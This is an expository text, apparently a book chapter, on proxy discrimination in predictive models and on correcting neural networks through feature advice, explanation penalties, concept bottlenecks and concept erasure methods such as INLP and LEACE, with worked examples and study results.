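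The effect of proxies varies widely in real data. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) compared prices calculated with and without race. Leaving race out narrowed the gap between the average prices for different racial groups but did not close it. Race still had substantial indirect effects on Black customers' prices through other features. These effects appeared to be much weaker for people the study classed as "Other".

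Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied programs that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. They surveyed eight tools commonly used in American criminal justice. All eight excluded race, and three also excluded some likely proxies, such as education or neighbourhood. None excluded criminal history or the current charge, which also tend to correlate with race.

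One study measured the effect of excluding race using 264,379 cases of Black and white men in New York City whom courts had released before trial. It compared a model that included race with one that did not, both using inputs similar to those of a widely used tool. Most weights differed by no more than 0.002. The largest difference was for drink-driving charges, which white defendants faced three times as often as Black defendants. With race in the model, such a charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 6.4 percentage points. Without race, it lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points because the charge partly stood in for being white.

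Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effects in such tools substantial, but these changes in the weights are small. The other features together explained only 8.5% of the variation in race, far less than the 81% of the variation in gender that the phrases explain in the hiring example. Small changes can still matter when a court ranks many people. In simulations, a model without proxy effects always released a higher share of Black defendants than one that only excluded race, and the difference was largest when the court released few people.

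### Keeping a feature in order to remove its effect

The model without proxy effects in those simulations had used race during training. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed the method, which they illustrated with data from a US programme for unemployed workers. It has two steps:

1. Train the model with all the features, including the one the user wants to exclude.
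2. When making predictions, replace the excluded feature with the same value, usually its average, for everybody.

The first step gives the feature a weight of its own, so that the other features don't act as proxies for it. The second step stops that weight from affecting the differences between people's scores. In the unpenalised hiring example, training with both features gives gender a weight of 0.8 and the phrases a weight of 0. The company then enters the average gender, 0, for every applicant. The weight of the phrases stays at 0, whereas leaving gender out of training had raised it to 0.72. All applicants get the same score, which is right in this example because the ratings depended only on gender and noise. If experience had also affected the ratings, it would keep its own weight.

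Yang and Dobbie give a more realistic example, also invented, with 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones have a criminal record. With race in the model, a record raises the predicted risk of missing court by 54.1 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 33.0. Without race in the model, a record raises the predicted risk by 70.7 points. The increase follows from the proxy formula, with a difference in shares in place of r. Black people make up 73% of defendants with a record and 22% of those without one, and multiplying this difference by 33.0 points gives the increase of about 16.7 points.

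| Model | Effect of a record, in points | Average risk, Black defendants | Average risk, white defendants | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 54.1 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Trained without race | 70.7 | 67% | 32% | 35 |
| Trained with race, then race held constant | 54.1 | 64% | 37% | 27 |

Excluding race reduces the gap from 60 points to 35, and holding race constant reduces it further to 27. The remaining gap exists because more of the Black defendants have a record, a difference the method does not adjust for. Someone could therefore still infer something about race from the output.

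The same idea works for models that don't simply add up weights. Let f(x, z) be the prediction of a model that uses both the permitted features x and the excluded feature z. A model trained to predict the average outcome without z will tend towards

Σ f(x, z) · P(z | x)

This averages the full model's predictions over the possible values of z, according to how common each value is among people with the same x. In effect, it guesses the excluded feature from the permitted ones. The alternative is

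Σ f(x, z) · P(z)

which uses the same mix of values for everyone.

In a simulation in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), a premium that left out gender still discriminated indirectly, because smoking was related to gender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's expected costs are $100 for a woman who doesn't smoke, and that being a man and smoking each add $100. Half the customers smoke, and men make up 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A model without gender charges smokers $280 and non-smokers $120, a difference of $160. Calculating the premiums as if each group were half men and half women gives $250 and $150, a difference of $100, which is the amount smoking itself adds to expected costs.

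The method can leave some of gender's influence in the model if training penalises large weights. In the ridge example, gender has a weight of 0.58 and the phrases have 0.18. Holding gender constant removes the effect of its own weight but not the effect of the phrases' weight. Because gender's average is 0, this gives the same result as setting its weight to zero, the repair that the doctor's team made to the asthma term. The designer can avoid the problem here by penalising only the phrases' weight. Training then no longer moves any of gender's weight to the phrases, and the weights return to 0.8 and 0.

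### What stands in the way

To hold a feature constant, a company has to know its value for the people in the training data. Lenders rarely record race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that checks based on estimated race can hide real disparities or produce false ones. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz suggest in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that lawmakers could require companies to collect and disclose data on protected groups. But someone who wants a model to ignore her religion may not want to tell the company what it is. Alice doesn't have this problem, because every message names its sender.

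The law may also forbid the first step. In the United States, Regulation B bars lenders' scoring systems from using race, sex and other listed factors. For government decisions, Yang and Dobbie describe a mainstream view that any use of race is probably unconstitutional. They disagree because their method uses race only to keep it from affecting predictions, but in 2020 they knew of no ruling on the question. Prince and Schwarcz, whom they quote, point out that the process explicitly distinguishes people by group in order to prevent the effects of doing so. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions probably makes Yang and Dobbie's argument harder to win.

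Many proxies also contain information that a model has good reason to use. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes a general agreement that using them does not amount to treating people differently because of their group. The length of a person's credit history can also be useful to a lender's model, but a very long history reveals that the person is old. Sharma suggests trimming such a feature instead of deleting it. If a lender recorded every history over 15 years as 15, the model could still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones but could no longer identify the oldest. In tests on synthetic and public data, a more general version of this adjustment made features less revealing and kept some of their predictive value. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which has an interest in alternatives to removing features. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For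 Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could limit how strong a proxy may be instead of banning every feature that correlates with a protected group.

Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the legitimate part of a proxy only if the data measure it fairly. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a Black person's criminal record overstates their risk compared with a white person's. Holding race constant doesn't correct this, because the model still treats all records alike. Yang and Dobbie say the only real solution is to find inputs without such errors. They also propose training the model on white defendants alone and applying it to everyone. This prevents biased records of Black defendants from affecting the weights, but a Black defendant with an unfair arrest on his record still gets a higher score because of it.

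The method is also harder to apply to a neural network that takes whole résumés as input. The company could add applicants' gender as a separate input during training and hold it constant afterwards. But the text contains many other clues to gender, so the network, like the ridge model, may rely partly on the text and partly on the separate input. The company couldn't remove the reliance on the text by setting a single weight to zero. Some researchers instead try to erase the concept of gender from the network's internal representation.

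## Passing advice about features to neural networks

A neural network that reads whole résumés has no weight for gender that the hiring manager could set to zero. She can, however, get a short list of words and weights that approximates a single decision. Suppose the list for one rejected applicant gives "women's" a weight of −0.4. If she crosses the word out, the list changes, but the network still scores applicants exactly as before.

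Weld and Bansal think it unlikely that anyone will find a general way to carry such an edit back into the original model, because the mapping from a complicated model to a simple explanation is "not invertible in general". Many different models share the same explanation, so an edited explanation doesn't single out one new model. This happens even with two parameters. Suppose a program scores messages for Alice's sports folder with

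score = a · (from Bob) + b · (from Bob and sent at a weekend)

where a and b are both 1. An explanation of a weekend message gives Bob's name a weight of 2, and Alice changes it to 0. At least three changes to the program fit her edit:

| Parameters | Bob's effect at weekends | Bob's effect on weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Original: a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a = −1, b = 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a = 1, b = −1 | 0 | 1 |
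| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three do what she asked for the message she was looking at, but only the last is likely to be what she meant. A network with millions of parameters has far more ways to satisfy the edit without doing what the user meant. Weld and Bansal still expect solutions for particular kinds of model. Researchers have mostly tried two approaches, turning the user's advice into training examples and adding a penalty to the training objective.

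### How LIME explains a prediction

Both approaches start from an attribution, and LIME is a widely used method for producing one. It works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier, not inspect it. To explain how a network sorted a message, LIME

1. makes many copies of the message and removes random words from each;
2. runs the network on every copy;
3. gives each copy an importance that depends on how similar it is to the original;
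4. fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs, using only a few words.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, write the last step as choosing the linear model g that minimises

Σ k(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

with a limit on how many words can have a weight. Here f is the network, x is the original message, x′ is a copy, and k is the similarity between them.

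Suppose a message contains "Bob" and "hockey", and the network gives it a 90% chance of belonging in sports. The chance drops to 50% without "Bob", 80% without "hockey" and 20% without either. If all four versions counted equally, the best linear fit would give "Bob" a weight of 0.5 and "hockey" a weight of 0.2. LIME counts versions closer to the original more heavily, which moves the weights towards 0.4 and 0.1. Alice would learn that the network relies mainly on the sender for this message, but not what it does with other messages.

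For a photograph, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and changes the colour of some patches instead of removing words. The copies are random, so two runs can produce different explanations. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the features it picked most often.

The input gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each feature changes, is a faster kind of attribution than LIME. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed both methods on small images. LIME took about 1.5 seconds per explanation and the gradient about 0.00005 seconds, even though they had not optimised the gradient calculation. The difference matters if a training program has to recompute every example's explanation at every step. Gradients only work for models whose output changes smoothly enough to have a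 slope, as it does in most neural networks.

### LIMEADE: from advice to new examples

Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *LIMEADE*, avoid having to invert the explanation. Their method treats the user's advice as a description of examples the network should have learned from, and creates those examples. Suppose a website recommends a research paper about language processing and explains that the term "BERT", the name of a language model, contributed to the choice. A user who wants more papers like this clicks a thumbs-up next to the term. LIMEADE then

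1. finds or generates examples that contain the chosen feature;
2. labels all of them positive, or negative if the user gave a thumbs-down;
3. gives more weight to examples that resemble the paper the user was looking at;
4. adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

The third step limits how far the advice spreads. "BERT" can refer to a gene in biology, so a thumbs-up on a language paper shouldn't bring in genetics papers. The approach resembles user co-training, which email researchers built for naive Bayes in 2008, but it works with models whose own features users can't read.

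Lee and colleagues tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, each trained to recognise one kind of object, such as a giraffe or a fire hydrant. The classifiers used image features from an existing neural network and started with two labelled images, one with the object and one without. Their average accuracy was 66.8%. Adding two more labelled images raised it by 8.21 percentage points, while using LIMEADE to give advice about regions of two images raised it by 9.33 points.

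LIMEADE did better for 16 of the 20 objects, but the difference was statistically significant for only seven. Its lead was largest for motorcycles (16.0 points, compared with 9.4 for labels), while labels worked significantly better for scissors. The researchers simulated users' advice from existing outlines of the objects, which are probably more accurate than a hurried user's clicks. When they started with ten labelled images instead of two, they found no significant benefit. As with marked words in simple text classifiers, advice seems to help most when there are few labels.

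They also built LIMEADE into a public website that recommends computer science papers. When a user rated a term, the program took the 100 papers in which the term was most prominent, averaged the network's numerical descriptions of them, and added the average to the training data as one artificial paper. In a study, 21 people each built one list of recommendations with this feature and one without it, then rated new recommendations from both without knowing which was which. The lists built without the feature scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Even so, all 21 participants said LIMEADE gave them more control.

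The results were slightly better on data from 30 other users' lists. With two rated papers, adding the users' advice about terms raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.884 to 0.899, and with ten, from 0.908 to 0.913. These users gave advice in addition to their ratings, whereas people in the study made about the same total number of ratings with either system. Advice may therefore improve a ranking when added to a fixed set of rated papers, but be no better than spending the same effort on rating more papers.

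Lee and colleagues also noticed that following a user's advice can leave the user with few new terms to rate. If a user approves "fairness", papers about fairness rise to the top, and "fairness" then dominates their explanations. The website therefore picks terms partly at random, which makes its explanations less faithful but gives users more to act on.

A more basic limitation of LIMEADE is that users can only tell it that a feature counts for or against an answer, not that it should ignore the feature. If the hiring manager marked "women's" as a positive sign, the network would learn to favour the word, when she wants it to ignore the word.

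### CAIPI: randomising the irrelevant part

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, lets a user tell a model to ignore parts of an input. It adds explanations to active learning, so a user who checks a prediction also sees which parts of the input contributed to it. When the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not matter. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example, randomises the marked parts, keeps the label and retrains the model on the enlarged data. Because the marked parts vary across the copies while the label stays the same, they don't help predict it.

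In a linear classifier, this pushes the unwanted weight towards zero. Suppose training gives two copies, x₁ and x₂, the same score. Then

w · x₁ = w · x₂, so w · (x₁ − x₂) = 0

Since the copies differ only in the marked feature, they get identical scores only if that feature's weight is zero. Training on the copies pushes the weight toward zero but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, because a classifier can put two copies in the same class without giving them identical scores.

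To test CAIPI, Teso and Kersting used 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture had a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The square was therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A network trained only on the original training pictures got just 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the square's shade randomised, raised this to 82%, and more copies raised it above 85%.

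Whether a correction works also depends on the model. In another test, two rules about pixel colours always agreed, so labels couldn't show which one the user meant. With corrections, a classifier that tends to use few features shifted towards the intended rule. Corrections had little effect on a similar classifier that readily spreads its weight over many features, and it kept using both rules.

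CAIPI doesn't correct unfair labels, which is a problem for the hiring manager. It would copy the rejected résumé without "women's" and label the copy as another rejection. The word would then no longer help the network predict rejections, but the labels would still reflect past managers' preference for men. The network could fit them using other clues to gender, as the retrained linear model did with men's phrases.

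### Penalising the wrong explanation

Instead of adding examples, Ross and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises. Their loss has three parts:

loss = −Σ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ · Σ (A_nd · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂x_nd)² + λ₂ · Σ θᵢ²

The first part is the ordinary error. For training example n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives class k. A confident wrong answer makes this part large.

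The second part encodes the user's advice. A_nd is 1 if the user marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 if not. The fraction after it is the input gradient, which measures how fast the sum of the log predicted probabilities over the classes changes as the feature changes. Squaring it penalises both positive and negative gradients. Because A has an entry for every feature of every example, a user can mark a corner as irrelevant in one picture but not in another.

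The third part is a common penalty on large parameters, θᵢ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count. Developers usually choose such constants by checking accuracy on held-out data, but here those data often contain the same shortcut, so a model that ignores the shortcut is less accurate on them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two parts are about equally large. They set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments.

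This is a soft constraint, in the sense used earlier for edits that conflict with data. Ross and colleagues chose it because people make mistakes when they mark features, and a soft constraint still lets the network use a wrongly marked feature if it is useful enough.

Their best-known test used handwritten digits and introduced the grey squares that Teso and Kersting later reused. A network trained on digits with squares reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing, where the squares' shades were random. The same kind of network reached 96% in testing when neither the training digits nor the test digits had squares. Penalising the gradients inside the squares recovered that accuracy. In a second test, the researchers added flower measurements to medical data about tumours. Removing these measurements from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference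 after training with the penalty.

These results from 2017 showed that advice about features could change a network's behaviour, but the task was easy. The images contained one simple planted shortcut, its exact location was known, and the rest of the image was enough to give the right answer. Lee and colleagues criticise this research for relying on artificial data that simple advice can fix. They describe a more realistic use by Liu and Avci, who penalised a hate-speech detector for relying on words such as "gay" and got a modest improvement on real data.

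### Six methods compared

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of correcting a network through its explanations. The comparison used images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside them that a network can use as a shortcut. The table shows test accuracy for four of the methods.

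| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM, a coarser map of important image regions | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for GradCAM maps that highlight the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Randomised copies, as in CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
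| Trained on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On the artificial images, most methods removed most of the damage, but the reward did not reduce it for clothing, because rewarding a network for using some features doesn't stop it from using others as well.

None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin photographs, although the test set excluded images with patches to make reliance on them easier to detect. The explanations improved, however. With the GradCAM penalty, the share of the patch area that GradCAM highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the network still used the patches, since they may never have affected its answers on images without them. But a user who saw only the new maps would have thought the correction had worked very well.

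The researchers also simulated careless users. When the feedback marked only half of each grey square on the digits, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 when the whole square was marked. Randomised copies raised it by 6.7 points instead of 20, because the unmarked half of the square remained in every copy. The randomised-copy method also needed many more marked images than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

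Another penalty method, CDEP, failed a sanity check. Correct feedback raised its accuracy on digits by 18.2 points, but feedback that marked an arbitrary area, containing neither the digit nor the square, raised it by 17.8. The improvement on this task therefore depended little on whether the feedback was correct.

### A gradient penalty that misses the feature

A gradient describes the slope of a function at one point. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it can be zero far from the boundary between two classes, and this allows a network to satisfy the penalty while depending completely on the forbidden feature. Suppose a hiring network has learned the score

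s(x) = 10 · tanh(20 · (x − 0.5))

where x is 0 for women and 1 for men. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Its slope here is 200 · (1 − tanh²(20 · (x − 0.5))), which gives the following values:

| x | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 0.000002 |
| 0.25 | −10.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.000002 |

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of an interview, a woman's chance is about 0.005% and a man's is about 99.995%. Every applicant in the training data has x = 0 or x = 1, where the curve is almost flat. The squared gradient there is about 0.000000000003, so multiplying it by 1,000 still gives almost no penalty. The chance changes only around x = 0.5, where there are no applicants.

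The straight line 20x − 10 gives the same scores, −10 for women and 10 for men, but its gradient is 20 everywhere, so its squared gradient is 400. Training could therefore replace the line with the curve, which would avoid the penalty without changing any applicant's score. The attribution for gender would drop from 20 to almost zero.

This example is extreme, and a penalty on large parameters would discourage such a steep curve. But the problem also appears in fitted models. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows a classifier trained with a gradient penalty. The classifier's slope along an irrelevant feature is almost zero at every training point, yet its decision boundary still bends as that feature changes. Forcing the model's output to change more gradually everywhere fixes this, but may make the model less accurate.

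The paper's preferred remedy is robust training. The program calculates how far the output could move if the irrelevant feature took any value in a range, rather than measuring the slope at one value, and trains the model to keep that movement small. In the hiring example, the range from 0 to 1 gives outputs from −10 to 10, which makes the dependence clear. According to the paper, this approach is limited when there are many irrelevant features, as in a photograph where the whole background should not matter.

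For a yes-or-no feature, the program can more simply run each application with both values and penalise the difference between the two scores, which is 20 here. CAIPI's randomised copies have a similar effect, because they would give applicants with x = 0 and x = 1 the same label, and the curve would get many of them badly wrong.

### When the explanation improves more than the model

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how often better attributions come with better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with each kind of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. They then trained networks in several ways, using the outline of the clothing as the user's advice, and tested them on images where the shortcut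 was random.

One method penalised any attribution outside the clothing, and another matched the attribution to the clothing's outline. These two methods increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A third method used the same outlines to create training images that showed only the clothing. It raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the attributions less than the other two did.

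The researchers also measured reliance directly, by showing the networks images with only the clothing or only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background, training on the clothing alone shifted the networks away from it most consistently. This worked less well for the tint, because cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothing. Résumés would pose the same problem, because clues to gender appear throughout the sentences that describe an applicant's experience.

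In one case, combining all the methods made a network more accurate and less reliant on the corner square, and moved the attributions strongly towards the clothing. Yet the attributions became a worse guide to what affected the network's output. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanation had changed more than the behaviour. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. An attribution is informative partly because nobody trained the network to produce it.

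They also point to earlier work in which researchers deliberately altered attributions without a matching change in the model's behaviour. Someone could do this to LIME, because a résumé with a third of its words missing doesn't look like a real one. A developer could build a program that recognises LIME's copies and scores them without using gender. LIME would then report that gender has no influence, while real applicants still got the same biased scores. The hiring manager can't rule this out by looking at more LIME explanations.

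Friedrich and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to penalties, since penalising one kind of attribution usually reduced the others too. On the digits, the gradient penalty cut the share of the grey square that gradients highlighted from 23.1% to zero, and the share that LIME highlighted from 59.8% to 32.1%. Accuracy also recovered, so the penalty changed more than the explanations. But the gradient attribution, which training had optimised, fell proportionally much further than LIME's, which is a good reason to check a correction with a different method.

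Testing a model on additional data sets is a better check than examining its attributions. A model that has learned the reason a user gave should be able to apply it there too. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses such tests, arguing that many popular attribution methods are poor guides to a model's behaviour. The hiring manager could similarly test the model on pairs of résumés that differ only in clues to gender, although someone would have to write them.

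### One shortcut replaces another

Even when a penalty stops a network from using one wrong feature, the network can start relying on another. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, two rules explained every label equally well: the four corner pixels had the same colour, or three pixels at the top all had different colours. The network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised the corners, it switched to the other rule and was still accurate. They turned this into a method for finding alternative rules by training a network, penalising the features it relied on most, and training again. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to stop the network from using the squares. After several more, the better features were penalised too, and in some cases the network began to use the squares again.

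The switch has the same cause as the proxy effect in linear models, since training still rewards the network for fitting the labels. Friedrich and colleagues may have found an example in the skin photographs. After they penalised reliance on the coloured patches, the explanations highlighted dark corners, a possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about. It isn't clear whether the network had started to rely on the corners or had been doing so all along.

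Li and colleagues found in 2023 that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, according to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024). The survey adds that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown. A user who checks only the feature she complained about would not notice that the model now relies more on another.

Friedrich and colleagues see an advantage in this, because each correction can reveal the next problem. A user could mark the patches, then the dark corners, and continue until the explanations looked sensible. They also suggest combining penalties for wrong reasons with rewards for right ones, so that the network learns what to use instead. Repeated correction is practical if there are two or three shortcuts and each has a clear location, which isn't true of gender in a résumé.

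Attributions also limit which features a user can give advice about. Teso and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights a red sports car. The network may have responded to the presence of a car, the type of car or the colour red, and the highlighted pixels are the same in all three cases. A user who wants the network to ignore the colour can't say so by marking pixels, because that would also tell it to ignore the car.

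## Removing or editing concepts inside a network

A user who wants a network to ignore the colour of a car needs "red" and "car" as separate items she can edit, but the network's input doesn't provide them. An image classifier receives pixels, and no single pixel means "red". A language model receives word pieces, so "goalkeeping" might arrive as "goal", "keep" and "ing", and no piece means "written by a man". Weld and Bansal list "vocabulary alignment", or matching a model's terms to the ones people use, among the methods needed to explain and control complex models.

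Each layer of a network represents the input as a list of numbers, called activations, which may encode concepts. Developers can make one layer's activations correspond to named concepts, search a trained network for a concept and delete it, or split the activations into thousands of small features and work out what each one means.

### Correcting a concept in a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that work in two stages:

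input → concept scores → answer

For knee X-rays, the first stage scores ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second stage uses only those scores to predict how severe the arthritis is, on a scale from 0 to 3. If a radiologist notices that the network has scored a flaw in the image as a bone spur, she can correct that score and the second stage recalculates the severity. Developers can convert an ordinary network by making one of its layers output exactly one number per concept, but they need concept labels for the training examples.

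The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly. On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the network's scores with radiologists' existing readings. Replacing two of the ten scores cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

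Corrections worked best when the researchers trained the two stages separately, with the second stage learning from the true concepts. In one model, they trained both stages together and put little emphasis on predicting the concepts correctly. Replacing that model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. The second stage had learned to use the first stage's "bone spur" score, which no longer quite corresponded to bone spurs.

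*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written description of the image as the bottleneck. On images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to each description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier responds to edits, but it probably overstates how much a user who doesn't know the answer could improve accuracy.

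Each of these corrections changes one prediction. To exclude gender, the hiring manager could use a bottleneck whose concepts include experience and qualifications but not gender. The second stage would then have no gender score to use, which would seem at first to solve the problem.

### Scores that carry more than their concept

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both was always no. This two-score bottleneck should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones, but a second network given only the scores did so with 69% accuracy, compared with the expected 50%.

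This is leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. The scores are probabilities that vary with how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 might score 0.03 on "is a 4" and a 0 might score 0.001. Both scores mean no, but the second network can learn to tell them apart. Joint training can't explain this result, because the first network had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task.

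Leakage can be much worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three unrelated concepts, but the bottleneck had slots for only two. They measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a positive example above a negative one. A network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. The bottleneck model, with both stages trained together, scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried most of the information about the third. Similarly, the hiring manager's network could learn to give experienced men an experience score of 0.92 and equally experienced women 0.91. Both scores would look sensible to her, but the second stage could still use the difference to separate the applicants by gender.

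The obvious remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information that gets through. Rounding helps, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about the input. Neither removing the correlations between scores nor adding spare slots for missing concepts stopped leakage.

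Some models have a side channel that passes information around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing these models to use a strict bottleneck can make them substantially less accurate. But Koh and colleagues note that a user can't cleanly edit one concept in a model with a side channel, because the network may also be inferring that concept through the side channel.

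Developers can at least test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images so they no longer match. A model that still predicts the answer well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, while LF-CBM, an existing type, leaked strongly.

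### The gender direction in word vectors

Most networks have no bottleneck, so developers have to look for a concept in activations that weren't organised around it. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the activations. Koh and colleagues' probes on their ordinary X-ray network had a typical concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They also warn that finding a combination of activations that predicts a concept doesn't show how to change that concept alone.

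A probe may also detect something other than the intended concept. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) tests concept-finding methods on training data where an example's surroundings almost determine its label, so a probe can look accurate by detecting only the surroundings. If most of the men in the manager's data are engineers, a probe for gender may mainly detect engineering, and deleting what it found would remove information she wants to keep.

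Early attempts to remove the concept of gender used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender by its position along the line from "she" to "he". They set that position to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", which left them equally close to "she" and "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained after the edit, because the vectors also stored it outside the he–she line. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and used a program to sort the edited vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited words then identified the original gender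 of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let the data determine what to remove. Their method, INLP, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction that the classifier used, by replacing each vector x with x − (w · x)w, where w is the classifier's list of weights, scaled to length 1.
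3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no classifier does better than guessing.

A linear classifier initially separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network, which isn't limited to adding up weighted coordinates, still reached 85.0%.

### Defeating every linear predictor

INLP needs many rounds because each one removes only what a single classifier happened to find. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when no linear predictor can succeed. Every coordinate of the representation must have zero covariance with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept that applies to a share p of the examples, the covariance is

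Cov(xⱼ, z) = p(1 − p) · (average of xⱼ with the concept − average of xⱼ without it)

It is zero only if both groups have the same average in coordinate j. A linear predictor's average output depends only on these averages, so it will be the same for both groups. The predictor could still give different outputs to individuals, but under the usual (convex) measures of error, that variation can't lower the expected error and may raise it, so the predictor can't do better than giving everyone the same answer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still contain some information about an example's group if the test uses rankings instead.

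LEACE makes the smallest edit that meets this condition. It rescales the representation so that all directions vary equally and independently, removes the part that correlates with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction. In Belrose and colleagues' test on the language model BERT, LEACE erased part-of-speech information by removing 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 without fully erasing it.

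They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used the edited representations to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, the gap rose to 15.8 points and accuracy improved by less than one point. Retraining undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap, much as it restored the bias in the linear hiring model.

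Part of the reason may be that LEACE equalises averages over everyone, not within each profession. A small example shows how much this can matter. Half the people in a data set are women. Of the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are professors, and for men the shares are reversed. The representation has two coordinates, one for gender (+1 for women, −1 for men) and one for profession (1 for nurses, 0 for professors). LEACE sets the gender coordinate to zero and subtracts 0.3 times gender from the profession coordinate:

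| Person | Profession coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female professor | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male professor | 0 | 0.3 |

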